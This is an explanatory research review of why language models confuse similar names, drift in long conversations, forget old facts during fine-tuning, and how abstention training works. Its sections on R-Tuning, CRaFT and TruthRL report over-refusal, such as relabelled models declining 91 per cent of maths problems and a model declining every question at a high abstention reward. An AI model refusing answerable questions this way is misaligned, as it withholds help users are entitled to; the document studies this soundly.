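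For associated errors, the last two methods did no better than chance. This is because the model recalls both "Honolulu" and "Chicago" in the way it usually recalls facts. Information moves from the representation of Obama's name to the end of the prompt, and one answer gets most of the probability. A detector that reads this activity can show that the model has recalled something about Obama, but not whether it was the fact the question asked for. The signals for familiar names have the same weakness.

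Some of this similarity comes from how the researchers defined the categories, since they sorted the errors by attention to the name. But corrupting the representation of the name or the last token also affected associated errors and correct answers in much the same way.

Associated errors are mostly about well-known subjects. For the subjects with the most Wikipedia views, 14 per cent of all answers were associated errors and 34 per cent were unassociated errors. For those with the fewest views, 1 per cent were associated and 94 per cent unassociated. Associated errors are also harder to prevent by fine-tuning. After Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline questions that had led to associated errors, it declined only 33 per cent of new questions of that kind. With the same method, it declined 82 per cent of those that led to unassociated errors.

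A surname can have a similar effect. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, invented 20,000 people and controlled how strongly a surname predicted facts such as a birthplace. As the link grew stronger, hallucination detectors performed worse and the models less often declined questions about people absent from their training data. The models had no right answer to recall for these people, but the pattern in the surnames let them guess with confidence. Models with a billion weights did no better than those with 100 million.

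They found something similar in real models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3, on SimpleQA. To estimate how closely a question and a model's answer were associated, they divided the number of Wikipedia articles that mention entities from both by the number that mention entities from either. If 100 articles mention one, 100 mention the other and 50 mention both, the score is 50/150, or 0.33. As this score rose, the models reported more confidence and repeated the same answer more often, even when it was wrong. In two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, most detectors did barely better than chance when the score was highest. A check that asks a question twice and compares the answers will miss many of these errors, because the model gives the same wrong answer both times.

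Tong and colleagues' detector removes the phrase the answer depends on most and measures how the model's preferences change. The model often switches to the right answer if the phrase was misleading, but usually just becomes less certain if its original answer was correct. On the scientist questions where Llama 3.1 8B knew both facts, this detector had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.52 to 0.73 for methods based on uncertainty or internal representations. The detector needs access to the model's weights, many extra runs and, in its main version, a rival answer for comparison.

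They also estimated how common different types of error are:

| Type of error | Scientist questions | TriviaQA (general trivia) |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the fact | 43% | 37% |
| It has learned a wrong fact | 5% | 48% |
| It knows the fact, but the context favours another answer | 35% | 11% |
| Its answer varies from run to run | 15% | 2% |

The two tests use different sorting rules, so the columns are not strictly comparable. But competing associations seem to explain a much smaller share of errors on ordinary trivia than on questions about people chosen because they are similar.

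### Similar terms and more common meanings

Words with several meanings cause the same kind of error. Bhatia and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B a prompt in which the word "river" showed that "bank" meant a riverbank. At layer 15, the best-matching words included "river" and "water". At layers 23 and 27, "money" and "finance" had replaced them, and the model answered as if the question were about a financial bank.

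The researchers scored each layer by how much of its match was with words that fitted the context. Across 750 examples, the final layer's score had a correlation of −0.86 with the error rate. A strong correlation is almost inevitable there, because the model's answer comes directly from the final layer. The gradual change through the layers is more informative, because it shows that this model had found the right meaning in earlier layers and then lost it. All four models in the study were very small, with between 135 million and about a billion weights.

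Many specialist terms also have a more common everyday meaning. In contract law, "consideration" means something of value that each side gives the other, but in everyday English it means careful thought. A chatbot that uses the everyday meaning to answer a legal question has made the same mistake as in the "bank" example. Saying that the question is about contract law should help, because the rarer meaning then fits the context better.

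A chatbot can confuse drugs with similar names, such as Celexa, a brand of the antidepressant citalopram, and Celebrex, a brand of the painkiller celecoxib. Questions about the two can differ by only a few letters, and the overshadowing formulas predict the most errors in such cases. A model may also learn a fact under one name for a drug, such as "Celebrex", but fail to produce it under another, such as "celecoxib". Including both the brand and generic names in the question should reduce both risks. These predictions come from experiments on people, places and invented facts, which don't show how often current chatbots confuse drugs.

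Pairs such as hypothyroidism (an underactive thyroid) and hyperthyroidism (an overactive thyroid) should be risky for the same reason. The two terms differ by only a few letters and are discussed alongside the same gland, blood tests and specialist, but the conditions need very different treatments.

### Drifting off the question

A detail in the prompt can lead a model to answer a different question. Hu and colleagues describe a user who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, since people usually walk such short distances, but the car has to be at the car wash. They wrote 500 everyday questions like this, in which an obvious association suggests the wrong action. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 3.6 per cent wrong, GPT-5.2 8.8 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 16.2 per cent and DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning 36.4 per cent.

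Extra text can have the same effect. In Schrödinger's thought experiment, a cat in a sealed box has an even chance of being alive. Zhang and colleagues changed the puzzle so that the cat was already dead when it was put in the box, then asked GPT-4o how likely it was to be alive when the box was opened. The model correctly answered 0 per cent to a short version of the question. When they added more of the usual details, such as the radioactive material, it answered 50 per cent. The word "dead" was still in the prompt, but much more of the text now matched the familiar puzzle. This is a single example, but the change is in the direction their formula for length predicts.

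People often leave out details at first and add them in later messages, whereas most tests give a model the complete task at once, according to Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation*. For *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Philippe Laban and colleagues split the instructions for complete tasks into pieces and revealed them over several messages. Performance fell by an average of 39 per cent across 15 models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to finisky's blog post about the study, *ICLR 2026 Outstanding Paper*. It fell even when the instructions were spread over only two messages.

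The average combines two effects. A model's performance in its best runs fell by only about 15 per cent, while the gap between its best and worst runs grew by 112 per cent. If a model scored 90 in its best runs and 70 in its worst, those scores would fall to roughly 77 and 34. Models could still often do the task, but whether they did depended much more on chance.

In February 2026 Laban's team repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onwards. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the loss in accuracy had shrunk from 39 to 33 per cent. Python programming improved most, with some models losing only 10 to 20 per cent. Laban suspects the losses could be worse in real conversations. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 came out after the retest.

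One cause is that models answer too early. They fill in missing details with assumptions, attempt a full answer and then rely on it when new information arrives. Suppose a user asks about Barbara McClintick and the chatbot describes Barbara McClintock instead. If the user then asks about "her work on barley", the chatbot's reply about maize genetics is now part of the prompt, so McClintock fits the conversation better than before. Tests of this behaviour covered tasks such as programming, mathematics and summarising, so how often it happens with names is unknown.

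Researchers disagree about the other causes. *SeDT* (2026) emphasises that models pay too little attention to requirements that users state mid-conversation. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that models are misreading what the user means, not losing any ability. Its remedy is a second component that rewrites the conversation as an explicit instruction before the model answers.

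The ability still seems to be there, because models in Laban's tests did much better when they received the same pieces together in a single message. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) used this difference for training. One copy of a model gets all the information at once, while another gets it spread over a conversation and is trained to match the first copy's answers. Trained this way, models with 3 to 14 billion weights reached 92 to 100 per cent of their single-message performance. A user can get some of the same benefit by starting a new conversation and putting the whole question, including who or what it is about, into the first message.

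## Why can fine-tuning on new facts damage old ones?

Fine-tuning can teach a chatbot about someone it knows nothing about, such as Barbara McClintick, but it can also damage what the chatbot already knows. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) found that as a model learns new facts, it starts to get questions wrong that it used to answer correctly. Later experiments suggest that the damage is worst when the new names resemble names the model already knows.

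### Sorting facts into known and unknown

To measure the effect, Gekhman and colleagues first had to find out which facts a model already knew. They took PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and a large set of questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They put each question to the model in ten different prompts. For each prompt they collected the answer the model gives when the software always picks the likeliest token, plus 16 answers with some randomness. They then sorted the questions into four categories:

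| Category | What the model did | Example question and answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Its likeliest answer was right in all ten prompts | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Its likeliest answer was right in some prompts | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Only some of the random answers were right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
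| Unknown | It was never right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

In one study, researchers fine-tuned a model on different mixtures of facts it already knew and facts it didn't, then tested it on questions about other facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its test accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training set), when it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. Up to then, removing the unknown facts from the training set made little difference to its accuracy. By 50 epochs the model had learned everything in the set, and its test accuracy had dropped.

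Overall accuracy dropped most when every training fact was unknown to the model, falling from 37.5 per cent at the best stopping point to 25.8 per cent after 50 epochs. On HighlyKnown test questions, it fell from 95.6 to 55.8 per cent, so the model was losing facts it had previously given every time.

A simple formula fitted the results well:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3K - 8.3U .$$

$K$ and $U$ are the known and unknown facts the model has learned so far, each as a share of the whole training set. If half the set is unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by about $8.3 \times 0.5$, or 4.2 points. In the half-and-half experiment, accuracy did fall from 43.0 to 38.8 per cent.

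The damage also spread to types of questions that were not in the training set. Learning unknown answers to "Where is X located?" could make the model worse at "Who founded Y?". Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model was probably learning to give answers that its knowledge did not support. They tested only one model, because just sorting the questions took more than 15 million runs.

### A second look at the lost facts

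Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, propose instead that learning new facts disturbs the stored versions of old ones. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion weights, on 8,000 HighlyKnown facts and 8,000 Unknown ones. They held back other HighlyKnown facts of the same kinds, such as which country a place is in, to test the models.

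In the smallest model, accuracy on the held-out facts reached 93 per cent within an epoch or two, as the model adapted to the question format. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. When the researchers left out the new facts, accuracy stayed at about 96 per cent, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the drop. The two larger models ended 11 to 12 points below versions trained only on known facts.

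Accuracy fell more on facts the models knew less securely. On MaybeKnown questions, the smallest model dropped from about 64 to 43 per cent, and the larger models lost 18 to 19 points. Kaplan and colleagues accept that some of these facts may still be in the weights but have become harder for the model to produce.

### Bergadena and Loc_fcfb46ee

To find the cause, they invented places and assigned each one to a real country. They made some of the names by recombining tokens from real places, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and used random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee" for the others. The question ("Which country is X located in?"), the countries and the training method were the same for both, and the model learned all the new facts in both cases.

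Learning a million new facts about city-like names lowered the model's accuracy on held-out facts by 39 points. With random identifiers instead, accuracy fell by 0 to 4 points, however many facts the model learned. Replacing the real countries with invented or random ones hardly changed these results. Accuracy still fell by 38 to 41 points with city-like names and by about 4 with identifiers, so the damage depended on the name in the question and not on the answer.

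The researchers also made names that fell between these extremes, by replacing one or two tokens of each city-like name with pieces of random identifier. They compared the representations of all four kinds of name with those of real cities, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Then they trained the model on 10,000 facts of each kind:

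| Invented names | Average similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| City-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| City-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The similarities come from the model's last layer before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning cannot have created them. They are better evidence than the two extremes alone, because a random identifier differs from a city name in many ways besides similarity.

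The model's internal activity changed in line with the losses. Kaplan and colleagues tracked how far the representations of held-out names in a middle layer moved from their original versions, measured as 1 minus the cosine similarity. This distance rose to about 0.05 within the first epoch, whichever names the model was learning. It stayed there when the model was learning identifiers but rose further, to about 0.11, when the new names were city-like.

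Damage to one stored fact from learning another with a similar representation is called *interference*.

### How learning about Bergadena could move Milan

Kaplan and colleagues explain interference with a simplified picture of a model's memory. Each name $x$ has a representation $k_x$, and each possible answer $y$ has a direction $u_y$, which the model uses to score that answer. The memory is a single table of numbers, $W$, made by adding up one entry for each stored fact:

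$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\, k_x^{\top},$$

where $f(x)$ is the stored answer for $x$. To look up a name, the model computes a score for every answer,

$$s_y(x) = u_y^{\top} W k_x ,$$

and gives the answer with the highest score. Suppose that all these lists of numbers have length 1 and that different answers are at right angles. Milan's own entry then adds 1 to the score for Italy. But each entry for a place in Greece also adds something to Milan's score for Greece, namely the overlap between that place's representation and Milan's.

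Now fine-tune the model on "Bergadena is in Greece". The training loss is $-\log p_{\text{Greece}}$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to answer $y$ for Bergadena. The slope of this loss with respect to each score is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_y} = p_y - \mathbf{1}[y = \text{Greece}] ,$$

so a training step raises the score for Greece and lowers the others. All these scores depend on $W$ through Bergadena's representation. With a step size of $\eta$, known as the learning rate, the table therefore changes by

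$$\Delta W = \eta\,(u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar u)\, k_{\text{Bergadena}}^{\top}, \qquad \bar u = \sum_y p_y u_y .$$

Milan's scores come from the same table. The score of any answer $y$ for Milan changes by

$$u_y^{\top}\,\Delta W\, k_{\text{Milan}} = \eta\; u_y^{\top}(u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar u)\, \times\, k_{\text{Bergadena}}^{\top} k_{\text{Milan}} .$$

The part before the multiplication sign does not depend on Milan, and the part after it is the overlap between the two names. If the first part is 0.1 for Greece, an overlap of 0.7 raises Milan's score for Greece by 0.07, while an overlap of 0.1 raises it by 0.01. Learning that Loc_fcfb46ee is in Greece changes the table just as much, but it affects Milan less because the names overlap less.

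One such push rarely matters, because Italy starts well ahead. Thousands of new facts push Milan towards many different countries, and the pushes partly cancel out, but their typical combined size still grows. Kaplan and colleagues estimate the chance that the model forgets Milan's country as

$$\Pr[\text{forget}] \approx g\!\left(\frac{m}{\eta\sqrt{S/d}}\right), \qquad S = \sum_j \left(k_j^{\top} k_{\text{Milan}}\right)^2 .$$

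- $m$ is Italy's lead over the next-best answer before fine-tuning.
- $S$ adds up the squared overlaps between Milan and all the new names, so it grows with both the number of new facts and their similarity to Milan.
- $d$ is how many numbers each representation contains.
- $g$ is some function that falls as the quantity in brackets rises.

More new facts, more similar names and a higher learning rate should therefore increase forgetting. Facts to which the model assigned a higher probability before fine-tuning should be forgotten less often, which fits the heavier losses among MaybeKnown facts.

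The theory predicts the order of the losses but not their size. City-like names were only about 1.6 times as similar to real cities as the identifiers were, yet the loss was five times as large, and the derivation does not determine how steep $g$ should be. It also assumes that the names' representations stay fixed during training, although the researchers saw them move, and that every new fact has a different answer, although there are far more invented places than countries.

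A more important gap is that the experiments compared whole sets of names, so they do not show whether teaching a model about Bergadena damages facts about Milan more than facts about a city with a less similar name. The theory predicts that it would, and also that teaching a model about McClintick would put facts about McClintock at particular risk. This would be fairly easy to test.

### Could the model just be running out of room?

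A model with limited storage might have to drop old facts to make room for new ones. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimates that models can store about 2 bits of knowledge per weight, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites another estimate of about 3.6. At 2 bits per weight, a model with 1.5 billion weights could hold 3 billion bits. Recording which of 200 countries a place is in takes fewer than 8 bits, so a million invented places would need about 8 million bits. Storing the eight random characters in each place's identifier would add 32 million, bringing the total to about 40 million bits, a little over 1 per cent of the model's capacity.

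Learning a million random identifiers made the model forget very few old facts. If pretraining had already filled most of the model's capacity for storing facts, it should have forgotten more.

### Or learning to guess?

Gekhman and colleagues' original explanation, a learned habit of answering, has better support. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, split the answers in an ordinary fine-tuning set into single claims and checked which ones Qwen3-4B could already recall. They then trained it on versions of the answers in which all, half or none of the factual claims were known to it. All three versions had the same prompts and the same 302 refusals. The researchers then asked each model for biographies of 500 people:

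| Known claims in training | Biographies refused | Claims correct when it answered | Number of correct claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 2,679 |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 4,268 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 3,680 |

Training on claims that the model did not know almost eliminated its refusals, although it saw just as many examples of refusing. This looks very much like a learned habit of guessing. The cautious model was more accurate but made fewer correct claims overall. The comparison is imperfect because the training answers averaged 16.5 claims in the first version and 12.6 in the last.

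Becker and colleagues' biographies include many people the model had little information about before fine-tuning, whereas Kaplan and colleagues tested facts that it had recalled reliably. A tendency to guess can explain why a model invents a career for an unfamiliar person, but it is harder to see why that tendency would make the model lose a fact it had recalled reliably, such as where Milan is.

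The test with invented names also counts against a general habit of guessing, because both kinds of name gave the model equal practice at answering questions about unfamiliar places. But the model could still have learned a narrower habit of guessing whenever a name looks like a city, while treating names that begin with "Loc_" separately. The results with graded names fit this explanation too, since a name with one token replaced looks more like a city than a name with two replaced. The movement of the representations favours interference, but it only accompanies the losses, so it does not prove what caused them.

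### Does the model stop looking at the name?

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) attribute this damage to attention in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a subject of study and a university, and used further pretraining to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B the facts for 2,000 of them. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about these four kinds of fact.

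When all the training questions about birth years concerned people new to the model, accuracy on the birth years of known people fell from 54.9 to 25.2 per cent. Accuracy on the other three kinds of fact fell much less. Training did more damage when all the examples of one kind of fact were new than when new and known examples were mixed, even with the same number of new examples.

As these losses grew, the model's attention just before answering shifted from the person's name towards the rest of the question. Adding a penalty that kept the output of the attention layers close to its original values reduced the losses on birth years and other affected facts. The damage also spread to similarly worded questions. After the model learned new facts through questions such as whether someone's birth year was odd, its accuracy fell by an average of 17 per cent on questions with similar wording but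 a different meaning, such as whether the year was even, compared with 7 per cent on questions with the same meaning but different wording.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found nearly the opposite. They trained a small model, with 44 million weights, on invented biographies and then fine-tuned it on new people. Its knowledge of the original people collapsed within a few hundred training steps, before it had learned much about the new ones, but its attention patterns barely changed. A tiny network without attention showed the same collapse, so Zucchet and colleagues attributed the damage to the feed-forward blocks, where new facts corrupt stored ones.

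Kaplan and colleagues' results support them. Training only the feed-forward blocks caused almost exactly the same loss as training the whole model, so damage doesn't require changing the attention weights, though attention can still shift when its input representations change. The difference may also come from the tests. Zucchet and colleagues' model kept completing the same kind of biography, while Dang and colleagues' model had to learn to answer questions, which may require attention to adapt.

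I think interference in the feed-forward blocks best explains why the model loses facts, though weaker attention to names may also contribute. The habit of guessing is a more convincing explanation for wrong answers to questions the model could never answer.

### Protecting the old facts

Kaplan and colleagues tried several ways of fine-tuning the 1.5-billion-weight model without the damage:

| Training method | New facts learned | Old held-out facts correct |
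|---|---|---|
| Train all weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Train only the feed-forward blocks | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Train only the attention weights | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Train all weights with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Train all weights on known facts only | – | 95.8% |

*Selective freezing* means leaving some of the weights unchanged during fine-tuning. Freezing everything except attention protects old facts because the model learns almost none of the new ones. This is fine for changing a chatbot's tone or format, but useless for teaching it about McClintick. It may also work less well on bigger models. The researchers report that the models with 7 and 8 billion weights still forgot facts when all the attention weights were trained, so they had to restrict training to one of the tables inside attention. They publish detailed figures only for the smallest model, where both versions worked.

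Removing unknown facts from the training set can also make a model forget facts it knew only weakly. The smallest model could initially answer about 15 to 17 per cent of the WeaklyKnown questions. After training on HighlyKnown facts alone, it could answer only 4 or 5 per cent, compared with about 14 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. Gekhman and colleagues had also found that training on MaybeKnown facts gave higher accuracy than training on HighlyKnown ones, at 43.6 per cent against 40.5.

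*Self-distillation* lets the model learn new facts while holding it close to an earlier version of itself. Kaplan and colleagues first train the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learns the question format. They keep a frozen copy, called the teacher, and continue training the original on all the facts with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_y p_{\text{teacher}}(y)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(y)}{p_{\text{model}}(y)} ,$$

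averaged over the tokens. (The full version also rescales the scores before comparing them.) $L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual next-token loss. The sum is zero when the model and the teacher give the same probabilities, and grows as they move apart. $\lambda$ sets how much this counts, and was 1 in the main experiments.

For a new fact, the two parts of the loss conflict. The task part rewards the model for answering that Bergadena is in Greece, while the other part pulls it toward the teacher, which still spreads its probability over several countries. So the model learns new facts a little later and slightly less completely, and a larger $\lambda$ slows this learning further. But accuracy on old facts ends only about 2 points below its peak, instead of 15. Training also requires running a second copy of the model.

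Limiting how far the weights could move did not work nearly as well. The best of four such methods, LoRA, which trains small add-on tables of weights instead of the full ones, kept 83.4 per cent of old facts. In another test, with city-like names, comparing only the teacher's 76 most likely tokens protected old facts about as well as comparing the whole vocabulary, while comparing 76 random tokens gave no protection. This fits the memory theory, in which the damage comes from plausible rival answers becoming more likely.

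The researchers then tried the same methods on a more realistic task. They fine-tuned the smallest model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses that contains facts only incidentally. They used another model to judge how often the fine-tuned model's responses were better than reference responses.

| Method | Responses preferred | Old facts correct at the end | Change from the peak |
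|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 38.8% | 82.0% | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.5% | 79.5% | −7.4 points |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% | −1.7 points |
| Attention only | 47.2% | 86.0% | −0.9 points |

The ordinary version peaked at 86.9 per cent after three epochs, then declined. The test had only 229 factual questions, so self-distillation's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning comes to about 13 questions. The preference scores also varied by a point or two between runs. These results are in the same direction as the main experiment's, but much less certain.

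Dang and colleagues' remedy, *KnownPatch*, changes only the order of the training data, saving a small batch of facts the model already knows for the end. When these known facts made up the last 20 per cent of the training data, accuracy on old facts came close to that of a model trained on known facts alone. Mixing the same facts in throughout worked less well. A final batch of 5 per cent also helped. So did a batch with no facts of the kind being tested, so the benefit does not come only from reviewing similar facts. KnownPatch is simple and takes little extra computation, but the published results cover old facts and do not show how many of the new facts the model retains after the last stage.

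Other ways of retraining on old material have had mixed success. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) reports that models forget less when just 1 per cent of the fine-tuning data is pretraining text. Zucchet and colleagues found that retraining on old material helped their model recover but did not prevent the initial collapse.

The learning rate is worth checking before trying any of this. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) taught Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools, comparing two training settings. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, the model scored 1 point lower on the new task but preserved 9 points more of its earlier abilities. When settings were chosen for both learning and retention, ordinary fine-tuning did about as well on two of three tasks as a different kind of self-distillation,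 in which the teacher also sees the correct response. On the third task, legal exam questions, ordinary fine-tuning gained less and forgot more.

These experiments tested skills, which a model may be able to improve without storing much new information. Facts could be harder, since each one has to go into the weights separately. Kaplan and colleagues chose their learning rate with forgetting in mind, and their model still lost 15 points.

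### Do the largest models forget less?

There are reasons to expect larger models to forget less. They have longer representations, which means a bigger $d$ in the forgetting formula, and they are probably more confident about many facts. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* found that larger models kept more of what they had learned, while the smallest lost up to 80 per cent of the progress they had made in pretraining. Kaplan and colleagues' larger models also lost slightly less than their smallest one.

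Other results show no such advantage. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights and found the same trade-off between learning a new science task and keeping older abilities. *CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent relationship between size and forgetting across a wide range of abilities. Joshi and colleagues saw severe forgetting in a 14-billion-weight model with the wrong settings, and little or none with good ones.

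Dang and colleagues ran the experiment most relevant to facts. After one epoch of training on new facts, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 52 per cent of its accuracy on known facts of the same kind. Qwen3-8B lost 81 per cent and Qwen2.5-32B lost 74 per cent, even though the researchers used a lower learning rate for both. But the models had learned the known facts only shortly before, so they may have forgotten them much more easily than they would forget where Milan is.

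None of this covers models the size of Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Large models also store facts in shared weights and give similar names similar representations, so I would expect interference in the largest models too, but it is unknown whether they would lose ten points or a fraction of one. A company that fine-tunes one on its staff list could check by asking it, before and after training, about well-known people whose names resemble those of its staff. It could also skip fine-tuning on the list and have the chatbot look people up instead.

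## Can fine-tuning teach a model to say it does not know, or to ask who is meant?

Fine-tuning can teach a model to decline many of the questions it would otherwise get wrong. In several experiments this cut errors by half or more, but it usually also lost some right answers. Teaching a model to ask which Michael Jordan a user means is harder, because the model first has to detect that the question is ambiguous.

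### Relabelling what the model gets wrong

The simplest method changes the answers that the model learns to reproduce. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had models with 3 to 13 billion weights answer every question in a training set once, then compared their answers with the answer key. The training text gave each question and its right answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model had been right or "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. In a variant, an expression of uncertainty replaced the right answer to the questions that the model had got wrong. Many later researchers use this variant, with "I don't know" as the new answer, and also call it R-Tuning.

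The original version still trains the model on correct answers it did not know, and this kind of training made Gekhman and colleagues' model lose older facts. Replacing those answers avoids such training.

Zhang and colleagues tested their models on questions that have no answer because they contradict common sense or involve an invented concept. The models declined 87 to 99 per cent of them. With ordinary fine-tuning, the same models declined only 1 to 35 per cent, although the prompt allowed them to refuse. These results are weaker evidence about how models handle questions on obscure but real facts, because nothing in those questions looks wrong.

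They also tried a version that needs no answer key. The model answered each question ten times, and they labelled the half with the most varied answers "unsure". This version did better than the original in eight of twelve comparisons, but it would label a question "sure" if the model gave the same wrong answer every time.

### Why relabelled models refuse too much

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) report in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* that relabelling cut the share of correct answers from 45 to 29 per cent on TriviaQA and from 25 to 16 per cent on Natural Questions, another set of factual questions. They call this over-refusal and give two causes.

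When a model is fine-tuned to say "I don't know", similar questions can get opposite labels. Suppose the model correctly describes Barbara McClintock's work but gets Barbara McClintick's wrong. In the training data, the question about McClintock keeps its answer, while the almost identical question about McClintick is labeled "I don't know". If the model represents the two questions in much the same way, it may learn to decline both.

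The other problem is that the labels go out of date. When Zhu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B only on questions it already answered well, it also improved on 69 per cent of the questions where it had given the right option a probability below one half. Labels fixed before training would keep teaching the model to decline questions it had become able to answer.

Their remedy, CRaFT, starts with such a trial run and drops the "I don't know" label from any question on which the model improves. Among the remaining wrong answers, it gives that label only to those the model is least certain about. This reduces over-refusal but leaves the most confident errors out of the training set.

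Over-refusal can spread to unrelated subjects. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a model on school mathematics after it had been trained on factual questions by relabelling. It declined 91 per cent of the problems and solved 2 per cent. Before the training, it had solved 83 per cent.

### One training step, with two outcomes and with three

Reinforcement learning does not need fixed labels, because it scores whatever the model currently writes. In the method that Wei and colleagues use, called GRPO, the model answers the same question several times, and another model judges each answer. The training program then compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the whole group:

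$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)} .$$

Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Another term keeps the model from moving too far from its original version.

Suppose a model answers a question ten times. It is right three times, says "I don't know" twice and is wrong five times. A two-outcome reward gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. A three-outcome reward gives "I don't know" 0 instead of −1.

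| Response | Number | Two-outcome reward | Advantage | Three-outcome reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 3 | +1 | +1.53 | +1 | +1.38 |
| "I don't know" | 2 | −1 | −0.65 | 0 | +0.23 |
| Wrong | 5 | −1 | −0.65 | −1 | −0.92 |

When the reward has only two outcomes, training discourages "I don't know" exactly as much as a false answer. With three outcomes, the average reward is −0.2. "I don't know" scores slightly above that, so it becomes more likely, though right answers still gain the most.

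If the model had been right six times and wrong twice, the average would be +0.4 and abstentions would have an advantage of −0.5. By Wei and colleagues' formula, abstentions gain when wrong answers outnumber right ones and are discouraged only when right answers outnumber wrong ones. Wei and colleagues nevertheless describe any group with a right answer as one that discourages abstention.

The difference is greatest when the model never gets the question right. With eight wrong answers and two abstentions, the two-outcome reward is −1 for all ten, so the model learns nothing from them. The three-outcome reward gives abstentions an advantage of +2 and wrong answers one of −0.5.

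### What TruthRL achieved

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B with the three-outcome reward on CRAG, a set of factual questions, then tested them on CRAG and three other sets. In their best-known result, Llama's wrong answers on CRAG fell from 43.5 to 19.4 per cent, and its right answers rose from 48.8 to 56.6 per cent. In that test the model also received retrieved documents.

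The results without documents are a better test of stored knowledge. These are averages over the four sets:

| Model | Training | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 32.1% | 53.1% |
| | Two outcomes | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| | Three outcomes | 31.0% | 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 22.7% | 61.4% |
| | Two outcomes | 28.6% | 70.6% |
| | Three outcomes | 18.6% | 12.9% |

When trained with the two-outcome reward, both models answered almost everything, which increased both right and wrong answers. The three-outcome reward removed more than half of the errors, but Llama gave about one fewer right answer per hundred questions and Qwen about four fewer.

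The method depends on a good judging model. When Wei and colleagues replaced it with simple fixed rules, the trained model answered 3.6 per cent of the questions, all incorrectly, and declined the rest.

### How much should "I don't know" earn?

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the reward for abstaining, $r$, while keeping +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above $(1 + r)/2$.

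They trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. The table gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, in that order. The break-even column comes from the formula.

| Abstention reward | Break-even chance | Granite 3.3 2B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
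| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The formula explains much of this pattern. Each question has four options, so a blind guess has a 25 per cent chance of being right, and at a reward of −0.5 abstaining never beats guessing. Before training, Granite got 47 per cent of the questions right and Qwen 68 per cent. At a break-even point of 50 per cent, Granite suddenly began to decline most questions while Qwen still answered most of them. This may be because 50 per cent is just above Granite's average but well below Qwen's. At a reward of 0.3, Granite declined everything, presumably including some questions it knew well.

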